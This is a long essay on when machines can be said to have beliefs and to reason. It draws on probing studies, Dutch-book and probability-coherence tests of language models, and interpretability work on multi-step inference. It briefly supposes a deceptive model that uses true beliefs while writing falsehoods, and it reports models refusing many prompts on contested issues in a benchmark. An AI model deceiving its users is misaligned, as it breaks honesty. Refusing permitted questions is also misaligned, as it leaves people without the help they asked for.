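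Accuracy means that what a probe reads from a model's activations should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. They compare it to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, on which an interpreter of an unknown language must start by assuming that its speakers are right about most things. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on settled questions. Even high accuracy would not establish that the probe has found truth, because other properties go along with truth in any usable set of sentences, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

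This difficulty arises in practice. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did impressively well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added ones like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would give, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Like the predicate about Socrates, the probes fitted the cases used to build them but failed on new ones.

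Coherence concerns how the readings for different sentences fit together. A model that strongly believes a sentence should strongly disbelieve its negation, rewording a sentence should not change the reading, and the probe should also work on compound sentences. Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers. No one can say whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that is confident both that it does and that it does not is incoherent either way. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes largely on this basis, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that these too gave unreliable results when the wording changed. Even perfectly coherent readings could reflect something other than the model's beliefs. The opinions of most Westerners might be coherent enough, as might the facts of some imaginary world, and a model could represent either without believing it.

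Under the uniformity criterion, one decoding rule should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This matters partly because researchers most want to know what a model believes on subjects where they have no answers to train a probe on. Uniformity also guards against contrived attributions, because an observer who could choose a new rule for each sentence could find any belief in any activations, much as Putnam argued that a rock can be interpreted as implementing any finite automaton.

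The evidence so far is mildly discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false can differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. It is unclear whether this is due to the model or the probe. They also found that probes for logically more complex sentences work better at later layers, meaning later stages of the network's computation. A method that selected the right layer might find uniformity where a simple probe does not. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore call uniformity a pragmatic standard. A model that fails it might still track the truth in a piecemeal way that is little help to anyone studying the model.

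Use means that the model should draw on the representation when it produces text. As with the Othello network, a probe alone cannot show this, so testing it requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark changed activations from the pattern for a true statement to the pattern for a false one, or the reverse, and checked whether the model got worse at classifying statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a test closer to everyday belief, in which somebody asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

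Such tests are easier for grammar than for belief. If an experimenter changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two will write different things, so a test of use has to assume something about the model's goals, as the observer of the heating controller had to.

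All four standards apply to a model at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein consider adding a fifth, about how beliefs should change during training or as a model takes in new information from its context, but decide to wait until probing methods improve. McCarthy and Hayes could not postpone the question of how beliefs change, because their tests for reasoning and observation are both about where new beliefs come from.

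## How consistent and correct a machine's beliefs must be

McCarthy and Hayes asked whether a subsystem's beliefs are consistent, meaning they could all be true together, and whether they are correct. They did not say how strictly to apply either test.

Beliefs are closed under consequence if they include everything that follows logically from them. Credences are coherent if they all fit a single probability distribution. For example, coherent credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1.

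The heating controller shows that a machine's beliefs can have some of these properties and lack others. It sometimes believes that the room is cold and also believes that the window is not open, but it never believes the conjunction of the two, because its predicate covers only one bit at a time. It therefore fails closure in all eight of its states, though we would not call it confused. The electric blanket control on the cold window sill has a belief that is consistent but false. True beliefs cannot contradict each other, so an observer who finds a contradiction knows that at least one of the machine's beliefs is false, even without knowing which.

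### Why perfect consistency is too much to ask

Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) sets out a logic in which somebody believes a proposition if it is true in every possible world that fits what they believe. If q follows from p, then q is true in every world where p is, so anyone who believes p also believes q. The believer therefore believes every consequence of their beliefs and every truth of logic, which philosophers call logical omniscience. For example, somebody who had learned the rules of chess would already know whether White can force a win.

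No machine can meet this standard in general. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a statement in first-order logic follows from given premises. The same limit applies to guaranteeing consistency, because a set of beliefs is inconsistent exactly when a contradiction follows from it.

David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 suggests that even a sensible believer with plenty of time would be inconsistent. A historian has checked each of the 300 claims in a book and believes them all. Because such books usually contain errors, the historian also believes, and writes in the preface, that some errors must remain. These 301 beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

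Credences make the situation less puzzling. If the author gives each of the 300 claims a credence of 0.99 and treats errors as independent, the probability that the whole book is free of error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the author should be about 95 percent confident that it contains a mistake. These credences are coherent. The inconsistency appears only when somebody converts them into plain beliefs, for example by counting any claim with a credence above 0.9 as believed. A belief predicate forces this conversion because it allows only yes or no. An observer could therefore find a machine inconsistent just by applying a threshold to many coherent credences.

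One reply is that the author should not believe any of the claims outright, only that each is very probable. This restores consistency, but it leaves people with very few beliefs, because they could be wrong about almost anything. Another option is to give up closure, the requirement that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In classical logic every proposition follows from a contradiction, so closure would require an author with inconsistent beliefs to believe every proposition, including that Napoleon won at Waterloo.

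McCarthy asked only that beliefs be "as consistent as possible". He thought it especially important to avoid contradictions among purely analytic beliefs, such as those of arithmetic. He admitted that logicians do not treat consistency as a matter of degree, but he thought people and machines could maintain "areas of consistency". The 301 beliefs in the history book example fit this description well. Any 300 of them are consistent, and the preface causes no errors in the chapter on taxation.

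McCarthy did not say where an area begins and ends, which weakens this proposal because an observer could draw the boundaries around whichever beliefs happen to agree. It might be better to require consistency among the beliefs a machine uses together to make a decision, since a contradiction among those beliefs can change what the machine does.

### The controller's one-tick lapse

The heating controller uses all its beliefs to make one decision, and those beliefs sometimes conflict. Suppose the room has been cold for a while with the window closed, so the heater is running, and then the room warms up between ticks 0 and 1.

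| Moment | Room | c, o, h | What the controller believes about cold and heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 0 | Cold | 1, 0, 1 | The room is cold. The heater should run. |
| Just before tick 1 | Warm | 1, 0, 1 | The room is cold. The heater should run. |
| Tick 1 | Warm | 0, 0, 1 | The room is not cold. The heater should run. |
| Tick 2 | Warm | 0, 0, 0 | The room is not cold. The heater should not run. |

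Just before tick 1, the controller is wrong about the room, but its beliefs are consistent. At tick 1, it corrects its belief about the room. For one tick, the corrected belief conflicts with its belief about the heater, because h still depends on the old value of c.

Even at tick 1, the controller's beliefs do not strictly contradict each other. The heater should perhaps run in a room that is not cold, to dry the paint. The beliefs conflict only if the controller also believes that the heater should run exactly when the room is cold and the window is not open, and the controller's predicate does not include this belief. If an observer adds it to every state, four of the eight states become inconsistent, and the controller fails a strict consistency test.

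The observer could avoid this by reading h as the belief that the room needed heating a tick ago. The beliefs would then never conflict, but the controller would no longer have a belief about what it should do now, so the action test could not be applied. An engineer could instead rewire the controller so that h depends directly on the current sensor signals. That would also remove the lapse, but h would no longer follow from the controller's earlier beliefs, and the controller would stop reasoning. A machine that draws its conclusions one step after its premises will briefly keep some conclusions whose premises it has dropped, as people do when they keep packing for a moment after hearing that a trip is cancelled.

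So the lapse does not refute the attribution. The intended predicate even predicts the lapse, since it explains why the heater stays on one tick too long. A conflict between c and h that persisted while the sensor signals held steady would count much more against the attribution, because the belief about the cold would then no longer explain the belief about heating.

### What incoherent credences cost

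Dutch books are a standard way to measure how badly credences conflict. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose a person money whatever happens, even though each bet is fair according to that person's own credences. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of credences is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for such bets in the answers of fifteen models. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next one would fall in a certain range, measured in standard deviations. One especially incoherent set of answers included these three:

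| Next day's return, in standard deviations | Stated probability | Price of a ticket that pays $100 |
|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | $40.00 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | $38.33 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | $81.67 |

The first two ranges together make up the third, so the third probability should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bookmaker could buy the first two tickets from the model for $78.33 and sell it the third for $81.67, gaining $3.34. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bookmaker collects $100 on one of the narrow tickets and pays $100 on the wide one. Otherwise none of the tickets pays, so the bookmaker keeps the $3.34 in either case.

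Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. Here the stakes come to $300, so the profit is about 0.011 per dollar. They also show that this number is the smallest correction needed to make the answers coherent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent. This gives "as consistent as possible" a precise meaning, at least for credences.

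A language model has no money to lose, and a person with incoherent credences can decline to bet, but the argument still shows that the model has put two prices on the same thing. It does not show whether the model's credences are correct. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

Coherence also requires logical omniscience. If somebody has a credence of 0.5 in a mathematical theorem, anyone with a proof can pay them $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the theorem is true, and be sure of winning. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) mentions a weaker condition from 2016, which requires only that no computable trading strategy can earn unbounded profits. A reasoner with limited time can meet that condition and still be unsure about theorems it has not yet worked out.

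### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

The simplest test compares a machine's belief in a statement with its belief in the statement's negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tried it on Jev, a commercial model that answers a question with a probability instead of text, and on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applies. Some items, for example, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked the models separately whether it applied and whether it did not.

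The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, Li and colleagues first used the probability that the network assigned to "yes" as its next token, which gave an average difference of 0.293. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen leaned towards "no" on both questions. When they had it write out its probabilities instead, the average difference fell to 0.122, and the errors leaned towards "yes". The same network therefore seems to have different beliefs depending on how they are measured, much as the probes that Herrmann and Levinstein tested failed on negated sentences. Jev did worse on three questions than on two. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, although exactly one label had to be right.

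A negation test can also be too easy to pass. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) discusses a version that asks whether some premises entail a conclusion and whether they entail its negation, and that counts a violation only if the two probabilities add up to more than 1. A model that gives 0.1 to both passes. Those may be good answers when the premises entail neither, but a model that gave them to every question would never fail. Other tests can be too strict. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to read probabilities from models' activations and checked them against four inequalities, with a tolerance of one part in a hundred million. At most 0.206 percent of cases passed, as one would expect with noisy measurements.

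A model's probabilities can be much more consistent when researchers ask related questions together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, using 30 sets of questions. When they put each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule of probability they tested in more than half the sets. When they asked the same questions within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 percent of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in only one set. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, which was nearly coherent when they asked about all 14 ranges of returns at once.

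Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't keep the same set of probabilities from one chat to the next. A sceptic could say that a model which sees its earlier answers only has to do some arithmetic to make the next one fit, so consistent answers don't show that it has beliefs.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, offers some evidence against the sceptic, because Potash put each question to the model separately. The test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a 0.7 probability that the source is careful. It also gives a certain report a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. It should then give the report an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75. Potash compared figures calculated this way with the models' direct answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol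 and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. But on the simpler invented cases, every model's answers fitted together almost perfectly when the records stated all the numbers, so part of this success is arithmetic. The gaps grew when the records used phrases like "most sources are careful", especially for claims made up of several linked parts, where some models had sizeable gaps even with every number given.

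Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation in a model's answers from contradictions that persist across wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps varied around values other than zero, so averaging would not remove them. Gaps like Gemini's are a much better candidate for inconsistent belief.

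The gaps also reveal errors. If the direct answer is 0.65 and the calculated one is 0.75, at least one of them must be off by 0.05 or more, whatever the true value is. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. An observer without an answer key can therefore treat incoherence as a warning of inaccuracy, though an imperfect one. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) examined how models revise their probabilities on new evidence and found that rules of thumb often led to better results than exact calculation from the model's own probabilities.

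### Credences that drift and standards that shift

A coherent believer's credences should not move in a predictable direction. If someone expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident on average, they should be more confident already. Their credences should therefore form what mathematicians call a martingale, a sequence whose expected future value always equals its present value.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for drift by having Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers left in the context. Although those answers contained no new facts about the question, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers before settling. Giving the model five of its own independently drawn answers at the start removed most of the drift. Kim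 and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers summarize how uncertain the model is. They note that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but does not prove one.

Models show a different kind of instability when they have to keep a secret. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models played a version of twenty questions in which they were supposed to choose a target silently and answer guesses about it. The target shifted from turn to turn. The models may never have chosen one at all. Between turns, an instance has only its weights and its text, so an unwritten choice lasts only if the network arrives at it again each time.

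Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested whether models hold people to a rule that the models don't follow themselves. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and asked how likely each arrangement was. Then they said that one of the two had recently performed surgery and asked again. Both models updated their starting probabilities on this evidence about as well as people do. In further experiments, the models condemned the competence and morals of a person who had reasoned the same way, and did so more harshly than human subjects had.

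This is not quite a contradiction, because a model can believe both that the man is probably the doctor and that it is offensive to say so. The low rating for competence is harder to excuse, because the person had only done what the model did. The order of the questions caused a plainer inconsistency. Both models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery, so the person who operated must be the doctor. Claude gave 100 percent in all 210 trials when it had to say this first, but typically 95 percent when the question about nurses came last.

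### Which failures shrink in stronger models

Early results on whether larger models are more consistent were mixed. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a very modest form of closure by asking whether a model that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird also agreed that blackbirds have wings. There was no clear trend with size, and the best performer was Claude Instant 1.2, a small and cheap model. By contrast, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which larger models broke the rules of logic and probability less often.

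The studies from 2026 mostly support the second view. In Potash's test, the average gap was more than four times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, as for GPT-6.1 Sol. Longer reasoning did not explain the difference. The two most coherent models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote nearly 17,000 and was no more coherent. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three equivalent forms: a probability threshold, penalties for two kinds of error, and a bet. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was framed as a bet. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

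The trend has exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models, ahead of the newer and stronger Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Betting against it would yield a guaranteed profit of about 0.002 per dollar staked, compared with about 0.2 for the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2. But adding an irrelevant remark such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, and the worst of these remarks increased it about tenfold.

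Consistency has improved least with capability on contested issues. For *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) collected about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes that they are necessary and even beneficial. Another model scored how far the two responses agreed, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27, GPT-4 scored 24 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Three Claude models scored between 66 and 69. Refusals raised some of their scores, because two refusals count as full agreement. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 30 percent of the prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored about as high while refusing only 7 percent.

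These scores measure consistent belief only if the responses are sincere assertions. A debating student who argues for a motion on Monday and against it on Tuesday has not changed any beliefs. For this reason, Andrews recommends testing coherence within one fixed role. VAL-Bench prompts models for what "you believe", but a model may well respond as if told to argue one side, and the low GPT scores could then reflect instruction-following more than inconsistency.

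## When a machine reasons from what it believes

To find out whether a machine reasons, an observer has to look at how one of its states leads to the next. McCarthy and Hayes ask, "do new beliefs arise that are logical consequences of previous beliefs?" Consistency alone is not enough, because a set of beliefs can be consistent even though none of them came from any other, as in a memorised list of the world's capitals.

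This wording requires the new belief to follow logically from earlier ones. The test must also require the earlier beliefs to cause the new one, which the word "arise" only suggests. Suppose Maria believes that every train to York is late today and that hers is a train to York. Before she puts the two together, a loudspeaker announces that her train is late, and she believes it. Her new belief follows from her earlier ones, but she would have formed it without them, so she has not reasoned.

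A causal connection without a logical one is not enough for reasoning either. In *What Is Inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2014) imagines a depressive person in whom the thought of having fun regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought doesn't follow logically from the first.

A machine therefore reasons its way to a belief if the belief follows from some of its earlier beliefs and is caused by them. An observer can test for the causal link by changing one earlier belief and checking whether the machine still reaches the same conclusion. The loudspeaker would still have convinced Maria if she had thought her train was the one to Leeds.

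The test requires a machine to draw only some of the consequences of its beliefs, so it does not demand logical omniscience. McCarthy and Hayes had in mind a kind of program that McCarthy first described in 1959 as the Advice Taker, which stores its information as sentences in a formal language. They call this information adequate for a problem if the sentences imply that a certain strategy will solve the problem. The program must still be able to find the proof. A machine can hold every premise it needs and never reach the conclusion, and language models often fail in this way.

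### Two controllers that heat alike

The heating controller copies its sensor signals into c (cold) and o (open window). One tick later it sets h to 1 if c was 1 and o was 0. An engineer can test for causes by flipping one bit in its memory between ticks.

| Engineer's change | c, o | Beliefs about the room and window | h at the next tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | The room is cold. The window is not open. | 1 |
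| Flip c | 0, 0 | The room is not cold. The window is not open. | 0 |
| Flip o | 1, 1 | The room is cold. The window is open. | 0 |

Each belief makes a difference by itself, so the controller's beliefs about the room and the window lead it to believe that the heater should run.

It is less clear whether the conclusion follows. That the room is cold and the window is not open doesn't logically imply anything about what the heater should do. It would if the controller also believed that the heater should run exactly when both of those things are true, but the controller has no such belief, and adding it would make half of the states inconsistent. The controller passes McCarthy's 1979 version, which also allows "plausible" consequences. It passes the 1969 version only if the observer treats the wiring as a rule of inference instead of a missing belief.

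Now consider a second controller with the same sensors and the same heater. It has two bits, m and k, and the heater runs whenever k is 1:

m(t+1) = x(t) and not y(t)

k(t+1) = m(t)

This controller combines the two signals as they arrive and passes the result on one tick later. In both machines, the heater's bit at tick t+1 equals x(t−1) and not y(t−1). If their starting states match, they heat at the same ticks, whatever the sensors send. Here are both machines in the earlier run, in which the room turns cold and then somebody opens the window.

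| Tick | First controller (c, o, h) | Second controller (m, k) | Both heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | off |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | off |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | on |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | off |

At tick 3 the first controller believes that the room is cold and the window is open. The second controller has no separate state for that combination, because it would be in the same state if the room were warm and the window shut. Its circuit merges the two signals before storing anything, so an engineer cannot change its belief about the window without changing its belief about the cold.

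When m is 1, the second controller's state can be read in two ways. It could be a single belief, "the room is cold and the window is not open", from which the controller infers that the heater should run. It could equally be the belief "the heater should run at the next tick", in which case k only repeats it. McCarthy's rule counts only the beliefs that all the reasonably good predicates assign, so by that rule the second controller has no clear belief about the room. Only the first controller has two separate beliefs from which to draw a conclusion, and watching the heaters would not reveal this difference.

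### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) gives an extreme case of the same contrast. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. A judge types a remark, and the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The judge could not tell the machine from an intelligent person, yet Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that whatever intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

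No one could build such a machine. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible texts of a thousand letters, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the claim that behaviour alone could make something intelligent.

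Suppose the judge types that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale, then asks whether Moby is a mammal. The machine prints "Yes". An observer could credit it with whatever a person giving those replies would believe. By that belief predicate, the machine keeps adding beliefs in logical order. But if it stores only its place in the list, no part of its state corresponds to the belief about Moby and could cause the reply, just as no part of the second controller corresponds to the window. Without such a part, changing that belief alone is undefined in McCarthy's terms.

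If the machine stores the conversation as text, its answer does depend on the premise, and in the right way. An engineer can change "whale" to "trout" in the stored remark about Moby, and the machine will then find a different conversation and print "No".

Block's machine still has nothing that its different answers share. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Gareth Evans (1981) faced a similar problem about a tiny language whose ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned each sentence separately, while another has a single state for each name and each predicate. Both understand the same sentences, but the second loses ten at once if she forgets a name, while the first can lose one and keep the rest. Block's machine is like the first speaker, because damage to one entry in its list removes one reply and leaves its other replies about whales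 untouched, whereas a person who forgot that whales are mammals would lose every conclusion that rested on that belief.

It seems sensible to add to McCarthy and Hayes's test a requirement that the same belief state lead to different conclusions when combined with different other beliefs, because the belief is then more useful to an observer. The first heating controller barely meets this requirement, since its belief about the cold only ever leads to conclusions about the heater.

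### Rules that are not beliefs

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) explains why it can be right to treat wiring as a rule. Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises from a proof in Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and asks Achilles to treat it as someone who doesn't accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles therefore asks it to grant a further premise, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't see why it must accept Z. Achilles has to add D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and months later he is still writing down premises.

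The usual moral of Carroll's regress is that a rule of inference cannot be just another premise. For example, a theorem prover whose memory contains P and "if P then Q" will add Q only if its program includes an instruction to do so, and no number of extra sentences in memory can replace that instruction. However, Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that logic can do without axioms and use only rules. In the 1969 notation, the premises belong to the state a₁ and the rule belongs to the function A₁, which turns one state into the next. Trying to move all of A₁ into a₁ leads to Carroll's regress.

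So a controller whose rule is in its wiring is acceptable in principle. But an observer could describe any change of state as obeying some rule, including the depressive person's step from fun to suffering. The word "logical" in the 1969 test prevents this, because a logical rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The heating rule has no such guarantee. It is closer to a policy, and how good it is depends on what the heater is for.

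McCarthy also distinguished believing the laws of logic from merely using them. Many programs of the 1970s could use modus ponens, the rule that leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q, but they could not reason about their own ability to use new facts. For McCarthy, believing modus ponens requires a language with sentences about sentences and a reflection principle, which connects a sentence with claims about it, such as the claim that it is provable. He saw a similar limit in the chess programs of the time. Their beliefs almost always concerned particular positions, and none could represent a general remark about a weak pawn that White might exploit. They could apply a good deal of chess knowledge without believing it. On this account, a machine can reason without beliefs about logic and needs them only to reason about its own reasoning.

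### Whether a reasoner must see the connection

Boghossian thinks that inferring takes more than using a rule. Under his taking condition, people infer only if they take their premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. This explains what is missing in the depressive person, who doesn't regard the fun as evidence of suffering. Ulf Hlobil (2014) added in the condition's favour that it would be very odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think the streets are wet". The oddity is easy to explain if inferring involves taking the rain as a reason.

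If taking A and B to support Z is itself a belief, then it is Carroll's premise C again, and the person now has to infer Z from three beliefs. To avoid this problem, Boghossian suggests that taking consists in following a rule, and he suspects that nobody can analyse rule-following further. He also limits the condition to conscious, deliberate reasoning, so a dog that works out where its ball went is not a counterexample.

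Crispin Wright replied that the extra state is unnecessary, since it is enough for the thinker to accept the conclusion for the reason that they accept the premises. John Broome replied that to follow a rule is to be disposed to take the step and to find that it seems right, which includes being open to correction on checking. In *Against the Taking Condition*, Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way (2016) argue that no version of taking both avoids the regress and serves Boghossian's purpose.

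A simple theorem prover, which adds Q whenever it finds P and "if P then Q" in memory, counts as reasoning on some of these accounts but not on others. It passes the 1969 test, because Q follows and the prover won't add Q if somebody deletes P beforehand. Whether it meets Wright's condition depends on whether having a reason is more than having the right cause. It doesn't meet Broome's, because nothing in it corresponds to a step seeming right or to checking a step. Boghossian would probably also deny that it reasons, since he has argued that no mere disposition amounts to following a rule.

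The Missouri program, the proof checker from the 1969 paper, does surprisingly well by comparison. It accepts a line only after verifying that the line follows from earlier ones, so its acceptance depends on a judgment that those lines support the new one. If it also rechecked old lines and withdrew the bad ones, it would have much of what Broome asks for. Carroll's regress still has to stop somewhere, and in this program it stops at the wiring that takes it from "this step is valid" to accepting the step.

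The taking condition seems too strict for McCarthy's purposes. Somebody who repairs a program needs to know which stored premise led to a bad conclusion, and the program's view of the connection between the two usually adds nothing. That view would matter more to somebody who wanted to hold the machine responsible for its conclusions.

### What a checked proof establishes

Lean, a modern relative of the Missouri program, accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step obeys the rules. AI systems now write long proofs that Lean accepts. Acceptance is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, so the lines in the file pass the logical half of the reasoning test, but it doesn't show whether the system believed those lines or used the earlier ones to reach the last.

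McCarthy illustrates the difference with an eight-by-eight board that has two diagonally opposite corners removed. Thirty-one dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cannot cover the rest of the board. If one colours the board like a chessboard, the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but every domino covers one of each. McCarthy calls this a creative proof because the statement of the problem does not mention colours.

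Three systems could produce this proof for Lean in different ways. One copies it from a textbook in its training data. Another tries millions of random lines until Lean accepts a sequence. The third represents the fact that a domino covers one square of each colour and derives the impossibility from it. The three files could be identical, but only the third system inferred the result from things it believed, and an observer would have to intervene on its internal states to know that.

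### Intermediate steps inside a language model

Researchers have done this for some much simpler inferences. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

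To find out, they trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It approximates the network's activations with 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept such as Texas. They then traced which features promoted which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

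Because the substitute is imperfect, they tested this account on the original network. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated the features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is very close to flipping one bit in the heating controller. The experimenters changed one intermediate state, left the prompt alone, and got the answer that follows from the new state. Even if a feature for Texas is only a concept, it arguably functions here as the belief that *Dallas is in Texas*, because it appears in response to Dallas and determines which capital comes next.

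Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that leads from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas, alongside the longer route. When two routes lead to the same answer, cutting one may not change the answer, so a failed intervention would not have shown that the model did no reasoning. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are successes. But the Dallas result doesn't seem limited to one model, since *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and others found a very similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

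One network can be Block's look-up machine at one stage of its training and a genuine reasoner at another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer network on invented facts. In everyday terms, the facts were like "Ann's employer is Bolt" and "Bolt's city is Rome", and a two-step question asked for the city of Ann's employer. The training data included every individual fact but only some of the two-step combinations.

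The network soon answered the combinations it had seen almost perfectly but failed on new ones. Zhang and colleagues then replaced its internal representation of the middle item, Bolt, with a representation of Bolt taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. The network had a separate route for each question, like the entries in Block's list. After much more training, it answered new combinations too, and the replacement no longer reduced accuracy. Random noise in the same place did reduce accuracy, so the network was still using the representation there. Bolt now had one representation that served in many inferences, as Evans's criterion requires.

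The network never learned to answer one kind of question, in which the second fact had not appeared in any combination during training. It could state both facts but not combine them, however long it was trained. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different roles of the network's layers. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it to the output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find Bolt, but the upper layers then need Bolt's city, which they never learned to work out from a representation of Bolt. When the researchers made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four and ran the network twice, it could use the same knowledge for both steps and answered all the kinds of question.

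This network's information was adequate in McCarthy and Hayes's sense, but the network could not use the second fact where it was required. A belief predicate would list both facts without recording that difference. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related pattern in ordinary language models, which failed to combine two newly trained facts but could combine one new fact with one learned earlier.

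In very large models, researchers can sometimes see the moment an inference fails. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6) add up to. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning. The researchers put a row of dots between the question and the answer, which gave the network extra positions to compute over, and decoded the activations at each dot into the number they most resembled.

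When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, one atomic number appeared over the early dots and the other later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had usually failed to add numbers it already had.

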